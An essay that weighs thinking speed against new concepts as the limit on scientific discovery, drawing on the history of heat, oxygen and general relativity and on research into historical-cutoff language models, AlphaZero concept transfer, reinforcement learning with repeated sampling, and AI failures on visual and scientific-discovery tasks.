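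In 1983, Carey and another psychologist, Marianne Wiser, studied the academicians' experiments and concluded that they had a single concept where we have two, temperature and heat. Temperature is how hot something is, and heat is the energy it takes in or gives off as it warms or cools. A cup of boiling water is hotter than a lukewarm bath, but the bath can warm a cold room far more. The academicians thought of hot and cold things as sources that act on whatever is near them, and used thermometers to see how strongly they acted. Someone who thinks like this has little reason to ask when two bodies will reach the same temperature and stop affecting each other, and according to Wiser and Carey, the academicians never studied that question.

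Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes a session in which the academy's members lined up ice, a mirror and a thermometer. They wanted to find out whether ice sends out cold that a mirror can reflect, as embers send out heat. A thermometer in that position gets colder, but only because it loses heat to the ice.

About a century later, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black put equal weights of ice-cold water and ice in separate glasses in a warm room. The water warmed by 7 degrees Fahrenheit in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours to melt and reach the same temperature. If heat flowed into both glasses at the same rate, the ice absorbed enough to warm the same weight of water by 147 degrees, but the melted water was only 8 degrees warmer than the ice had been. The rest of the heat, enough to warm the water by 139 degrees, had melted the ice. Someone with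 a single concept for heat and temperature would have to say that the ice was getting hotter for hours, because it was absorbing heat, and also that it wasn't, because its temperature stayed the same as it melted.

Black also described mixing mercury at 150 degrees with an equal volume of water at 100. The mixture settles at 120, so the mercury loses 30 degrees while the water gains only 20. If degrees measured heat, a third of the heat lost by the mercury would have vanished. Black explained that mercury needs less heat than an equal volume of water to warm by one degree.

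The Florentines had ice, thermometers and pendulums for timing, so they could have done the melting experiment. This makes them a good example of concepts being the limit. But they met for only ten years, and their successors separated heat from temperature within about a century, with no change in the human brain. A community that thought a thousand times faster, and didn't have to wait for the ice to melt, might have done the same in five weeks.

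The academicians may also have had other reasons for missing it. In *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, Boschiero uses their letters and manuscripts to argue that they built only experiments they could interpret in favour of their own philosophies of nature. People trying to win an argument about what cold is may overlook other things, whatever concepts they have. Their published book is also an incomplete guide to their thinking, since Giannini (2023) found that it regularly omits geometrical demonstrations they used in their debates about freezing.

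### Thirty years with the same gas

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known general account of such cases in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted. Results that don't fit the framework accumulate, and if enough of them resist explanation, the field enters a crisis, which may end with a new framework replacing the old one. Kuhn called the old and new frameworks *incommensurable*, a word from geometry for lengths with no common measure, because their supporters use some of the same words but sort the world into different categories. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth.

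In 1774, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. Chemists at the time believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Priestley concluded that his gas was air with the phlogiston removed, so it could absorb more phlogiston from a flame. Antoine Lavoisier concluded that burning things take something in, which he named oxygen. Priestley knew Lavoisier's theory and the experiments behind it, but he was still defending phlogiston when he died, thirty years after his own experiment.

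Joseph Priestley, a very good chemist, had thirty years to think about oxygen and never accepted the new theory of it. But he understood the theory well enough to argue against it, and most chemists accepted it within about twenty years. So incommensurable frameworks don't prevent people from grasping each other's ideas. Donald Davidson, whose argument against untranslatable languages was partly aimed at Kuhn, remarked that Kuhn himself explains the old theories well in modern words.

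Kuhn's account doesn't favour concepts over speed as clearly as people often assume. If ordinary puzzle-solving produces the crisis that leads to a new framework, faster scientists should reach that crisis sooner. However, Kuhn also observed that the people who introduce new frameworks are almost always very young or new to their field. Such people enter human science every year, but a single mind thinking for a thousand years would have no newcomers unless it could somehow become a beginner again.

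### Discoveries that several people made

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary elements, somebody will put them together, whoever happens to be alive. In 1961, Robert Merton suggested that discoveries are normally made by more than one person. He thought many discoveries that appear to have been made only once would have been made again if news of the first hadn't reached other researchers in time.

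If this is right, great insights come when enough people have done enough work, and they don't require an unusual kind of mind. A faster mind would do the same work sooner.

Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that the numbers look much like the result of chance. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The table compares Merton and Barber's discoveries with the number of apples that two or more men would reach for.

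| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's count | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model fits well, except that a few ideas attracted more discoverers than chance would predict. Price chose the number of apples to suit the data, so the match is less impressive than it looks. His model also implies that about 368 of the thousand apples would stay on the tree, a point Merton's argument doesn't bring out. Plenty of discoveries could therefore be within everyone's reach and still go unmade. Extra speed would help greatly here, since twice as many attempts would leave about 135 apples, and ten times as many would probably leave none.

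When several people made the same discovery independently, they already shared the concepts they needed to reach it. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population, and Newton and Leibniz both knew how to describe curves with equations. Such cases show that a new idea follows fairly quickly once the concepts it depends on are available. They don't show how long those concepts would take to appear, and some were missing for thousands of years.

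The discoverers also may not have found the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas list oxygen as a joint discovery by Priestley and the Swedish chemist Carl Scheele, although both thought about their gas in terms of phlogiston. Kuhn studied four people who announced the conservation of energy between 1842 and 1847. He found that they hardly seemed to be saying the same thing at the time, and only later scientists recognized their claims as versions of one idea.

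### Eight years to general relativity

General relativity is hard to explain if discoveries simply arrive when the evidence does. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, contrasts it with Einstein's two great discoveries of 1905. He says special relativity was hidden in the known results on electricity and magnetism, and the light quantum in measurements of heat radiation, so Einstein had to work out how to interpret them. For general relativity, he had little new evidence to interpret.

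In 1907, when Einstein was a patent clerk in Bern, an editor asked him for a review article on special relativity. According to Norton's *Einstein for Everyone*, most of physics needed little or no adjustment to fit the new theory, but gravity was the exception. In Newton's theory, if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at that same moment, but special relativity has no single "same moment" for places so far apart.

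The obvious repair was to let gravity travel at the speed of light, so that a change in the Sun's gravity would reach the Earth about eight minutes later. There were many ways to do this, all of which changed Newton's predictions very slightly. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, two of the best mathematicians of the time, saw no serious difficulty beyond having too many good solutions.

Einstein noticed that in these repaired theories a body moving sideways falls a little more slowly than one dropped straight down. Other physicists knew this and ignored it because the difference was far too small to measure. It bothered Einstein because it meant Galileo's rule, that all bodies fall at the same rate, was not exactly true.

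Einstein then had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that someone in free fall does not feel their own weight. He developed it by imagining a physicist in a closed box in empty space, being pulled along at a steadily increasing speed. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor catches up with both at the same moment, so from inside they seem to fall exactly alike, as they would under gravity. Einstein proposed that this is gravity, and that no experiment, including ones with light or electricity, could reveal a difference. This is the *principle of equivalence*. It gave him one example of gravity in which all bodies certainly fall alike. He could also see at once that clocks near the floor of the box run slow and that a beam of light crossing the box appears to bend.

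Einstein spent the next five years trying to generalise from this example. In 1912 he had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change over time, but it violated the conservation of momentum. He repaired it by limiting the principle of equivalence to infinitely small regions. Later that year he realised that gravity could be the curvature of space and time together. He didn't know the mathematics of curvature, which others had been developing since the 1850s, so he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann to help.

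Within months Einstein and Grossmann had a candidate based on the Ricci tensor, a set of ten quantities that describe how space-time curves at each point. It was exactly right for empty space, but they rejected it because it seemed to give the wrong answer for weak, unchanging gravity, where any new theory has to agree with Newton's. *Research Notes on Relativity*, an editorial account of Einstein's notebooks, traces the failure to their plausible assumption that space stays flat in such a field. In the final theory, it curves slightly.

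They published a different theory in 1913. It explained only 18 of the 43 seconds of arc by which Mercury's orbit drifted each century beyond what Newton's theory predicted. Einstein defended it for two years, until he found that it also failed for rotation and that his argument that no other theory was possible was wrong. In November 1915, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the last contained the final equations.

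### How much a faster Einstein would have saved

A mind like Einstein's running a thousand times faster could have done those eight years of work in three days. It would rarely have had to wait for observations, since Mercury's drift was already published and Galileo's rule was three centuries old. The two years after the wrong turn would have taken less than eighteen hours. Einstein recovered from that wrong turn without anyone giving him a new concept, which supports the view that a fast human would keep improving their own framework.

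Einstein's "happiest thought" is harder to explain by a lack of time. Physicists had known since Newton that all bodies fall alike, and by 1907 they had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Yet for more than two hundred years, hardly anyone thought it needed explaining. On this reading, more years of the same physics would only have made the measurements more precise.

Newton's theory of gravity had no special relativity to conflict with until 1905. Only two years later, Einstein had what he called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. That was quick. Poincaré and Minkowski had the same facts and didn't have the thought, but Minkowski died in 1909 and Poincaré in 1912, and we can't know what either would have done with another ten years.

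Other people were also getting close. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory, and *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2017) calls its central equation a harbinger of Einstein's. In 1913 Einstein preferred it to the other rivals, and his one criticism was philosophical. The following year he and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory could be written as a theory of curved space-time, so physicists might have reached curvature without the box. Hilbert is better evidence for how fast the search can go after the conceptual step. He heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and was close to the equations by November.

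Einstein also had to keep revising the principle of equivalence itself, not just work out its consequences. Norton (2020) shows that he weakened it in 1912 and effectively gave it up in 1913, when it clashed with the conservation of energy and momentum. Another of his guiding ideas, that inertia comes entirely from the other matter in the universe, is not true in the final theory. Norton thinks these principles could never have produced the theory alone. Einstein also relied on more ordinary requirements, such as conserving energy and agreeing with Newton, which he learned to turn into a method for finding equations.

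Janssen and Renn distinguish two strategies in Einstein's work on gravity. In the physical strategy, he modeled his theory on electromagnetism and made sure from the start that energy was conserved. In the mathematical one, he started from the geometry of curvature. Einstein said he solved the problem in 1915 by changing which expression he took to represent the gravitational field, and he called his earlier choice a "fateful prejudice". This change of representation came after two years of calculating in the old terms. It is hard to say whether those years delayed him or led him to see the mistake.

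### Can a language model make the jump?

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses this history to argue that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could not have invented general relativity however much computing power they had. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce explained them with a bag of beans:

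- *Deduction*: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
- *Induction*: these beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- *Abduction*: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy argues that Einstein can't have deduced his premises, because deduction starts from premises. Induction can't have supplied them either, because Newton's theory fit almost all the data, and a system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost none to reduce. The one known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by supposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. A system looking for the simplest fix would have done the same. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks Einstein did by imagining what the physicist in the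 box would feel. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of this, because they have only dealt with words. He proposes giving AI systems a simulated world in which they can act, so that they could, for instance, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions of 1915, and that it could find a mistaken assumption by testing which ones fit together. He lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted to satisfy, and a fast machine could check all 128 combinations of them. But a search through stated assumptions would have missed the assumption that space stays flat in a weak gravitational field, because Einstein and Grossmann took it for granted and no one had listed it.

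Zahavy's argument about induction is convincing against the idea that science only summarises data, but weaker against language models, which can look for contradictions between theories as well as errors in predictions. The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was already in print, and Zahavy himself thinks a model could have found it.

The claim about sensation is also open to doubt. Physicists could read that all bodies fall at the same rate, and could work out on paper that loose objects in an accelerating carriage all get left behind at the same rate. Connecting these facts requires noticing that one relation matches another. Penn and colleagues think this ability separates people from apes, and it doesn't obviously require a body. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but that is evidence about how he found the idea, and other minds might find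 it differently. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can already do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause that no one has yet described, but much human invention may also consist of recombining old descriptions.

The writer Ian Leslie, who is sympathetic to Zahavy, puts more weight on conviction. Faraday looked for a unity among the forces of nature partly because he believed that one God had made them. Such beliefs guide a scientist's search when the data don't. If Einstein had such a conviction and Poincaré lacked it, they differed less in their concepts than in what they were willing to leave unexplained. A machine could have that kind of preference without a body.

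Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with much of Zahavy's diagnosis but don't claim that the limit is permanent. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They find AI examples of the first two and put a question mark under the third. They also point out that a system that predicts well without an explicit theory can't have the kind of crisis Kuhn described, because when it makes errors, its builders retrain it and nobody learns which idea was wrong.

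AI systems have been solving famous open problems in mathematics throughout 2026, so it is no longer plausible that they are generally unable to find new ideas. But mathematical problems usually come with a clear statement of what would count as a solution, and Einstein's did not. In The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, the Yale physicist John Sous says that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but that it is unclear whether AI can run research from beginning to end, because interesting physics starts with something confusing. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), other physicists' reactions ranged from criticizing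 problems the AI had introduced to calling the proposal a publicity stunt. Because a person was involved throughout, the theory won't show whether the model could have chosen the question, even if it turns out to be right.

### Models that have read only old books

A more direct test is to train a model on nothing later than a certain date and see whether it makes the next discovery. In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a discovery they had never read about, to see whether they would start asking the right questions. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed using past breakthroughs such as relativity. In a fuller version of May 2026, they and two further authors set out how it would work:

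1. Experts choose a breakthrough without telling the system's builders, and collect everything people knew before it.
2. The system learns from this material and nothing else.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period, without hinting at which facts will turn out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers supply the results if people at the time could have obtained them.
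5. It passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The proposal does not specify a time limit, which is the most important setting for judging whether speed or concepts limit understanding. A system that passes after a day would support a very different conclusion from one that passes after the equivalent of ten thousand years.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known version of the proposal. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that at a conference in New Delhi he suggested training a model on all human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity. He expects an AI system to pass this test within the next decade.

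The choice of 1911 makes this test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the principle of equivalence in 1907 and his prediction that gravity bends starlight in 1911, so the model could read about both. It would still have the enormous task of connecting gravity with curvature and finding the equations, but Einstein would already have made the jump that Zahavy writes about. A test of that jump would have to cut off the model's reading between 1905 and 1907.

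Michael Hla has trained language models on text that predates relativity. His Machina Mirabilis project used text from before 1900 to train a model with about 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A follow-up of almost the same size, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens, or pieces of words, in books and newspapers from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity. To reach general relativity, the model would first have to discover special relativity, as Einstein did.

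*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could discover relativity, but they suggest testing such models on later ideas, including the paper in which Turing described his machines. So far they have reported a more modest experiment, in which they showed talkie a few examples in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write new programs. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. The best was a decoder for a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote it by changing a plus to a minus in the original program, so it had at least understood that decoding reverses encoding.

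Larger models do better at this task, so talkie may fail because it is too small. A model that can write only one-line programs would not derive general relativity even if it had every concept Einstein had in 1915, so we can learn almost nothing from these models' failures about whether a lack of speed or a lack of concepts held physics back.

Making them much larger is difficult because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. That is far behind the best models of 2026. They planned to release an intermediate model in the summer of 2026, but a review of such models that September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest. There is less text from before 1905,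 and much of it is in poor condition. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge can get into the training text. The talkie model should contain no information from after 1930, but it can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, describe his laws, and give some details about the United Nations. Libraries give some books the wrong date, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. A preface from the 1920s in a physics textbook from the 1890s could reveal the answer. Levine and colleagues also used a modern AI model, Claude, to judge talkie's replies while they trained it to hold conversations. They acknowledge that this made it less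 true to its period, and an earlier version replied in bullet-pointed lists after the training.

Researchers have started to measure how closely historical models keep to their cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how surprising 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 are to several of these models. Surprise rises around each model's cutoff date, as it should, but the increase begins shortly before. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, also found a gradual change that started early. Many of that model's sources were court chronicles that stopped in 1820, because the next ones weren't compiled until 1856. People often write about events years afterwards, so a model trained on text up to 1907 would probably have less information about the physics of 1906 than a physicist in 1907 had. The problem with gravity appeared in those years.

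*Time Machine Experiments* reports that telling a powerful modern model to forget everything after 1907 doesn't reliably work, though it would be far easier than training a model only on older text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology and tests whether modern models can reconstruct them. A model may still recognise a familiar idea in unfamiliar words, and it learned how to describe the problem from people who already knew the answer.

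Even a clean success would only show that a machine could make the discovery. To learn what had been holding it up, researchers would have to run the same model in two ways, either giving it a thousand times longer to think or telling it to treat gravity and acceleration as the same thing, with no extra time. If the hint helped much more than the time, that would be good evidence that the missing concept was the obstacle. The comparison needs a historical model capable enough to succeed at least some of the time.

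## Does more thinking time make up for what an AI system has not learned to represent?

Researchers can already use AI systems to compare extra time with extra concepts on problems easier than general relativity. An AI system's closest equivalent to thinking time is *test-time compute*, the computation it spends on a problem after training. What it can represent depends mostly on its training. Researchers can let one trained network work for a minute or a day without changing what it has learned, which nobody could do with a dog or with Einstein. They can also give two differently trained networks the same amount of time.

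More thinking time can let an AI system form some new concepts. A chatbot that reasons in writing can define a term and use it ten pages later, which gives it a new chunk without changing its network. But the chunk is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. Giving the chatbot more time is therefore closer to the frozen reading of a faster mind, in which the concepts stay the same, than to speeding up a person who keeps learning.

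### Sixty thousand positions against sixty million

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions it reaches. A faster program can look further ahead, while one that scores positions better doesn't need to look as far. The programs that first beat the best human players relied on chess knowledge that people had given them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, attribute these programs' superhuman strength to computing capacity, which let them consider far more lines of play than a person can.

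In 2018 Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examined about 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, examined about 60,000. It started with only the rules of chess and played millions of games against itself, from which its neural network learned to score positions and suggest moves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a match of a thousand games in which AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time and examined about one position for every ten thousand that Stockfish did.

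Comparing the number of positions AlphaZero and Stockfish examined exaggerates how much speed AlphaZero's representation made up for, because AlphaZero's network does far more arithmetic for each position and ran on special chips. A fairer comparison is between two versions of Stockfish on the same computer. In 2020, its developers added a small neural network for scoring positions. The new version examined fewer positions per second than the old one but played better.

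That network had learned from positions that the older Stockfish had scored by searching ahead. AlphaZero's network learned from the results of its own searches. In both cases, searching produced a better representation only because people had built a way to train a network on the results. Searching longer would not have changed the older Stockfish's own scoring rules.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

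AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that researchers can accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. Although AlphaZero is a very different learner from a human, it arrived at many of the same ideas, presumably because they are useful for playing chess well.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a pattern of activity in the network and searched for new ones in three steps:

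1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, in the preferred line.
2. They used example positions to teach the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept it only if that version then did better on new examples. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
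3. They compared the rest with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and dropped the 27.1 per cent that did not fit AlphaZero's games better.

The second step also shows how much time teaching an idea can save a learner. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version reached a level on that concept that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

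The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts and then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without explanation. Afterwards they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
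|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster hadn't considered this idea, but after seeing AlphaZero's line, he called it "clever" and explained why it worked.

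The study is weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts, because it had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. In the 2023 version, they add that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second round and then rejected it, perhaps because they trusted their old strategies more. Still, some of the best players in the world had missed these ideas in a game that people have studied for centuries, and they seem to have partly grasped them from four examples each. The ideas often combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways, so they don't show that AlphaZero has a primitive that people lack.

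### Longer answers and more tries

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computing. To think for longer, it has to write more, so developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can also use *repeated sampling*, giving the same model the same problem many times. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so it may take a different approach each time.

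If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a 1 per cent chance on each try has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries and is almost certain to in a thousand. If *p* is zero, more tries don't help. A model's *pass@k* is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries. It measures what the model can find, but someone or something still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

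Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to study the training behind "reasoning" models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Many people believed that this taught models new ways to reason. The researchers compared models before and after such training. For one of them, the results on competition-style mathematics problems were:

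| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems used in training, one try | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Problems used in training, 256 tries | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New problems, one try | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New problems, 256 tries | 69.1% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much more likely to succeed on its first try, but with 256 tries the original model solved more problems. On thirty problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a similar comparison on programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved 19 of those.

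Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. They acknowledge that even random typing would produce every solution after an astronomical number of tries, but their models needed only hundreds or thousands.

In these tests, more tries made up for nearly everything the training had added. We should expect this if the training gave the model guidance rather than new concepts, because a poorly guided search can find the same things if it runs longer. By contrast, a small model that learned from reasoning written by a much stronger one solved clearly more problems than the original model at every number of tries tested.

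### When training adds something new

Other researchers soon found exceptions. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a project called ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the original model did badly. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages on one family of artificial puzzles learned to solve the whole family.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that the original could not solve in 128 tries, but only when the model's earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what it could do. Most of the sceptical studies used ordinary mathematics and programming, which earlier training does cover heavily. The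 second condition resembles DreamCoder's need for problems easy enough to give it its first concepts.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found that this kind of training mostly helps with problems a model can already sometimes solve. It describes the other problems as lying behind a "coverage wall". In a simplified setting, models got past the wall when they could try new actions and then apply them to problems with a similar structure. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to combine familiar skills in patterns that the researchers had left out of training.

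AI models did much worse when they had to give up a familiar approach. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a standard method of solution and then tested them on related problems that needed a different one. Their scores stayed low, often at zero. The one clear gain, of ten percentage points, came from easy cases where the old method still worked. On one type of problem, where the original model had scored 70 per cent, training lowered the score by 30 points. Chess masters had a similar difficulty when noticing a famous five-move win kept them from seeing a three-move one.

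Studies from 2026 mostly agree that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little that is new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, raised the number of problems that models could solve in 256 tries. It found problems at the limit of a model's ability, added guidance from a teacher there, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the new patterns. The new ideas came from the teacher, as they do when children learn the list of number words.

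*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of thinking time with training. It covers twenty trained models and the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang separated three ways in which training can raise a score. The model can finish more often before it runs out of tokens, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that the original model got wrong in all eight tries.

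When the token limit was low, most of the change in score came from models finishing their answers. On problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 per cent and the original models scored 44 per cent. With about 64,000 tokens, the original models reached 80 per cent. On problems chosen in the same way at a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original models rose from 38 to 59 per cent with more tokens, close to the trained models' 65 per cent.

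When the original models had enough tokens, the trained models did better mostly because they made fewer mistakes. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that their original counterparts had not, but only about five of these successes held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the reasoning.

Yang also tried to supply the missing ideas directly, by giving a model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, such as which principle applies, while it trained on them. Across five versions of the experiment, the help changed how the model behaved during training, but there was no clear sign that it did better on new problems than a model trained without the help, so it may not have learned concepts it could reuse.

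All these experiments used fairly small models, and most stopped at a few hundred tries, so we can't use them to locate the limits of the largest systems. But they show that a low score on the first try is poor evidence that a system lacks a concept, because the system can often reach the answer when given more time.

### Counting mugs without steam

Extra thinking helps much less when a system has not taken in the problem correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers were looking for failures that would surprise people, and they developed every question from one that at least one model had answered incorrectly.

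The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer every version of a question correctly in four repeated runs. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and more time to reason improved the models' results on these questions far less than on text and symbols.

A likely explanation is that a model turns the picture into an internal description before it starts to reason. If that description leaves out which mug the steam belongs to, the model can write pages about the picture without recovering that detail. Looking again might help, as it would for a person, but that would be making a new observation rather than thinking longer about the old one.

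*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that require an intuitive understanding of pictures. It attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to inferring things the picture doesn't directly show, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. A few more tries would usually correct random slips, but errors that so many models share suggest that the models have not learned to represent something.

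But the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test reached 100 per cent when one success in four runs counted as a pass. So at least some of their failures were lapses in using an ability they had. We can't tell from these totals how many of the visual errors come from a missing representation.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also represent a subject well enough for one purpose but lack the concept that explains it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their next positions very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a single law, in which gravity depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them.

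The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like that law by training it a little further, this time to output the force on a planet. If it already represented orbits in terms of forces, it should have needed only a few examples. The forces it gave were wrong, and the formula that best described them was not Newton's and changed from one group of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned many separate rules of thumb for continuing an orbit.

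This experiment didn't test what the model would do with more time to think. But a predictor of this kind could use more time only to predict more of the orbit. It could trace a planet's path for a million years without forming the concept of a force, because nothing in its task requires one. Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without Newton's law of gravity, but he went on to ask what moved them.

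### Five worlds with unfamiliar laws

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency tested whether AI systems can discover laws by experiment. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a system, Albert, in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiments. The researchers placed Albert in five simulated worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causation. Each world had about five laws, deliberately unlike the real ones so that remembered science would mislead the system.

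Albert had up to 24 hours in each world, and the researchers counted the best of three runs. In the chemistry world, it found all five laws when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five laws, and there were some that no model found.

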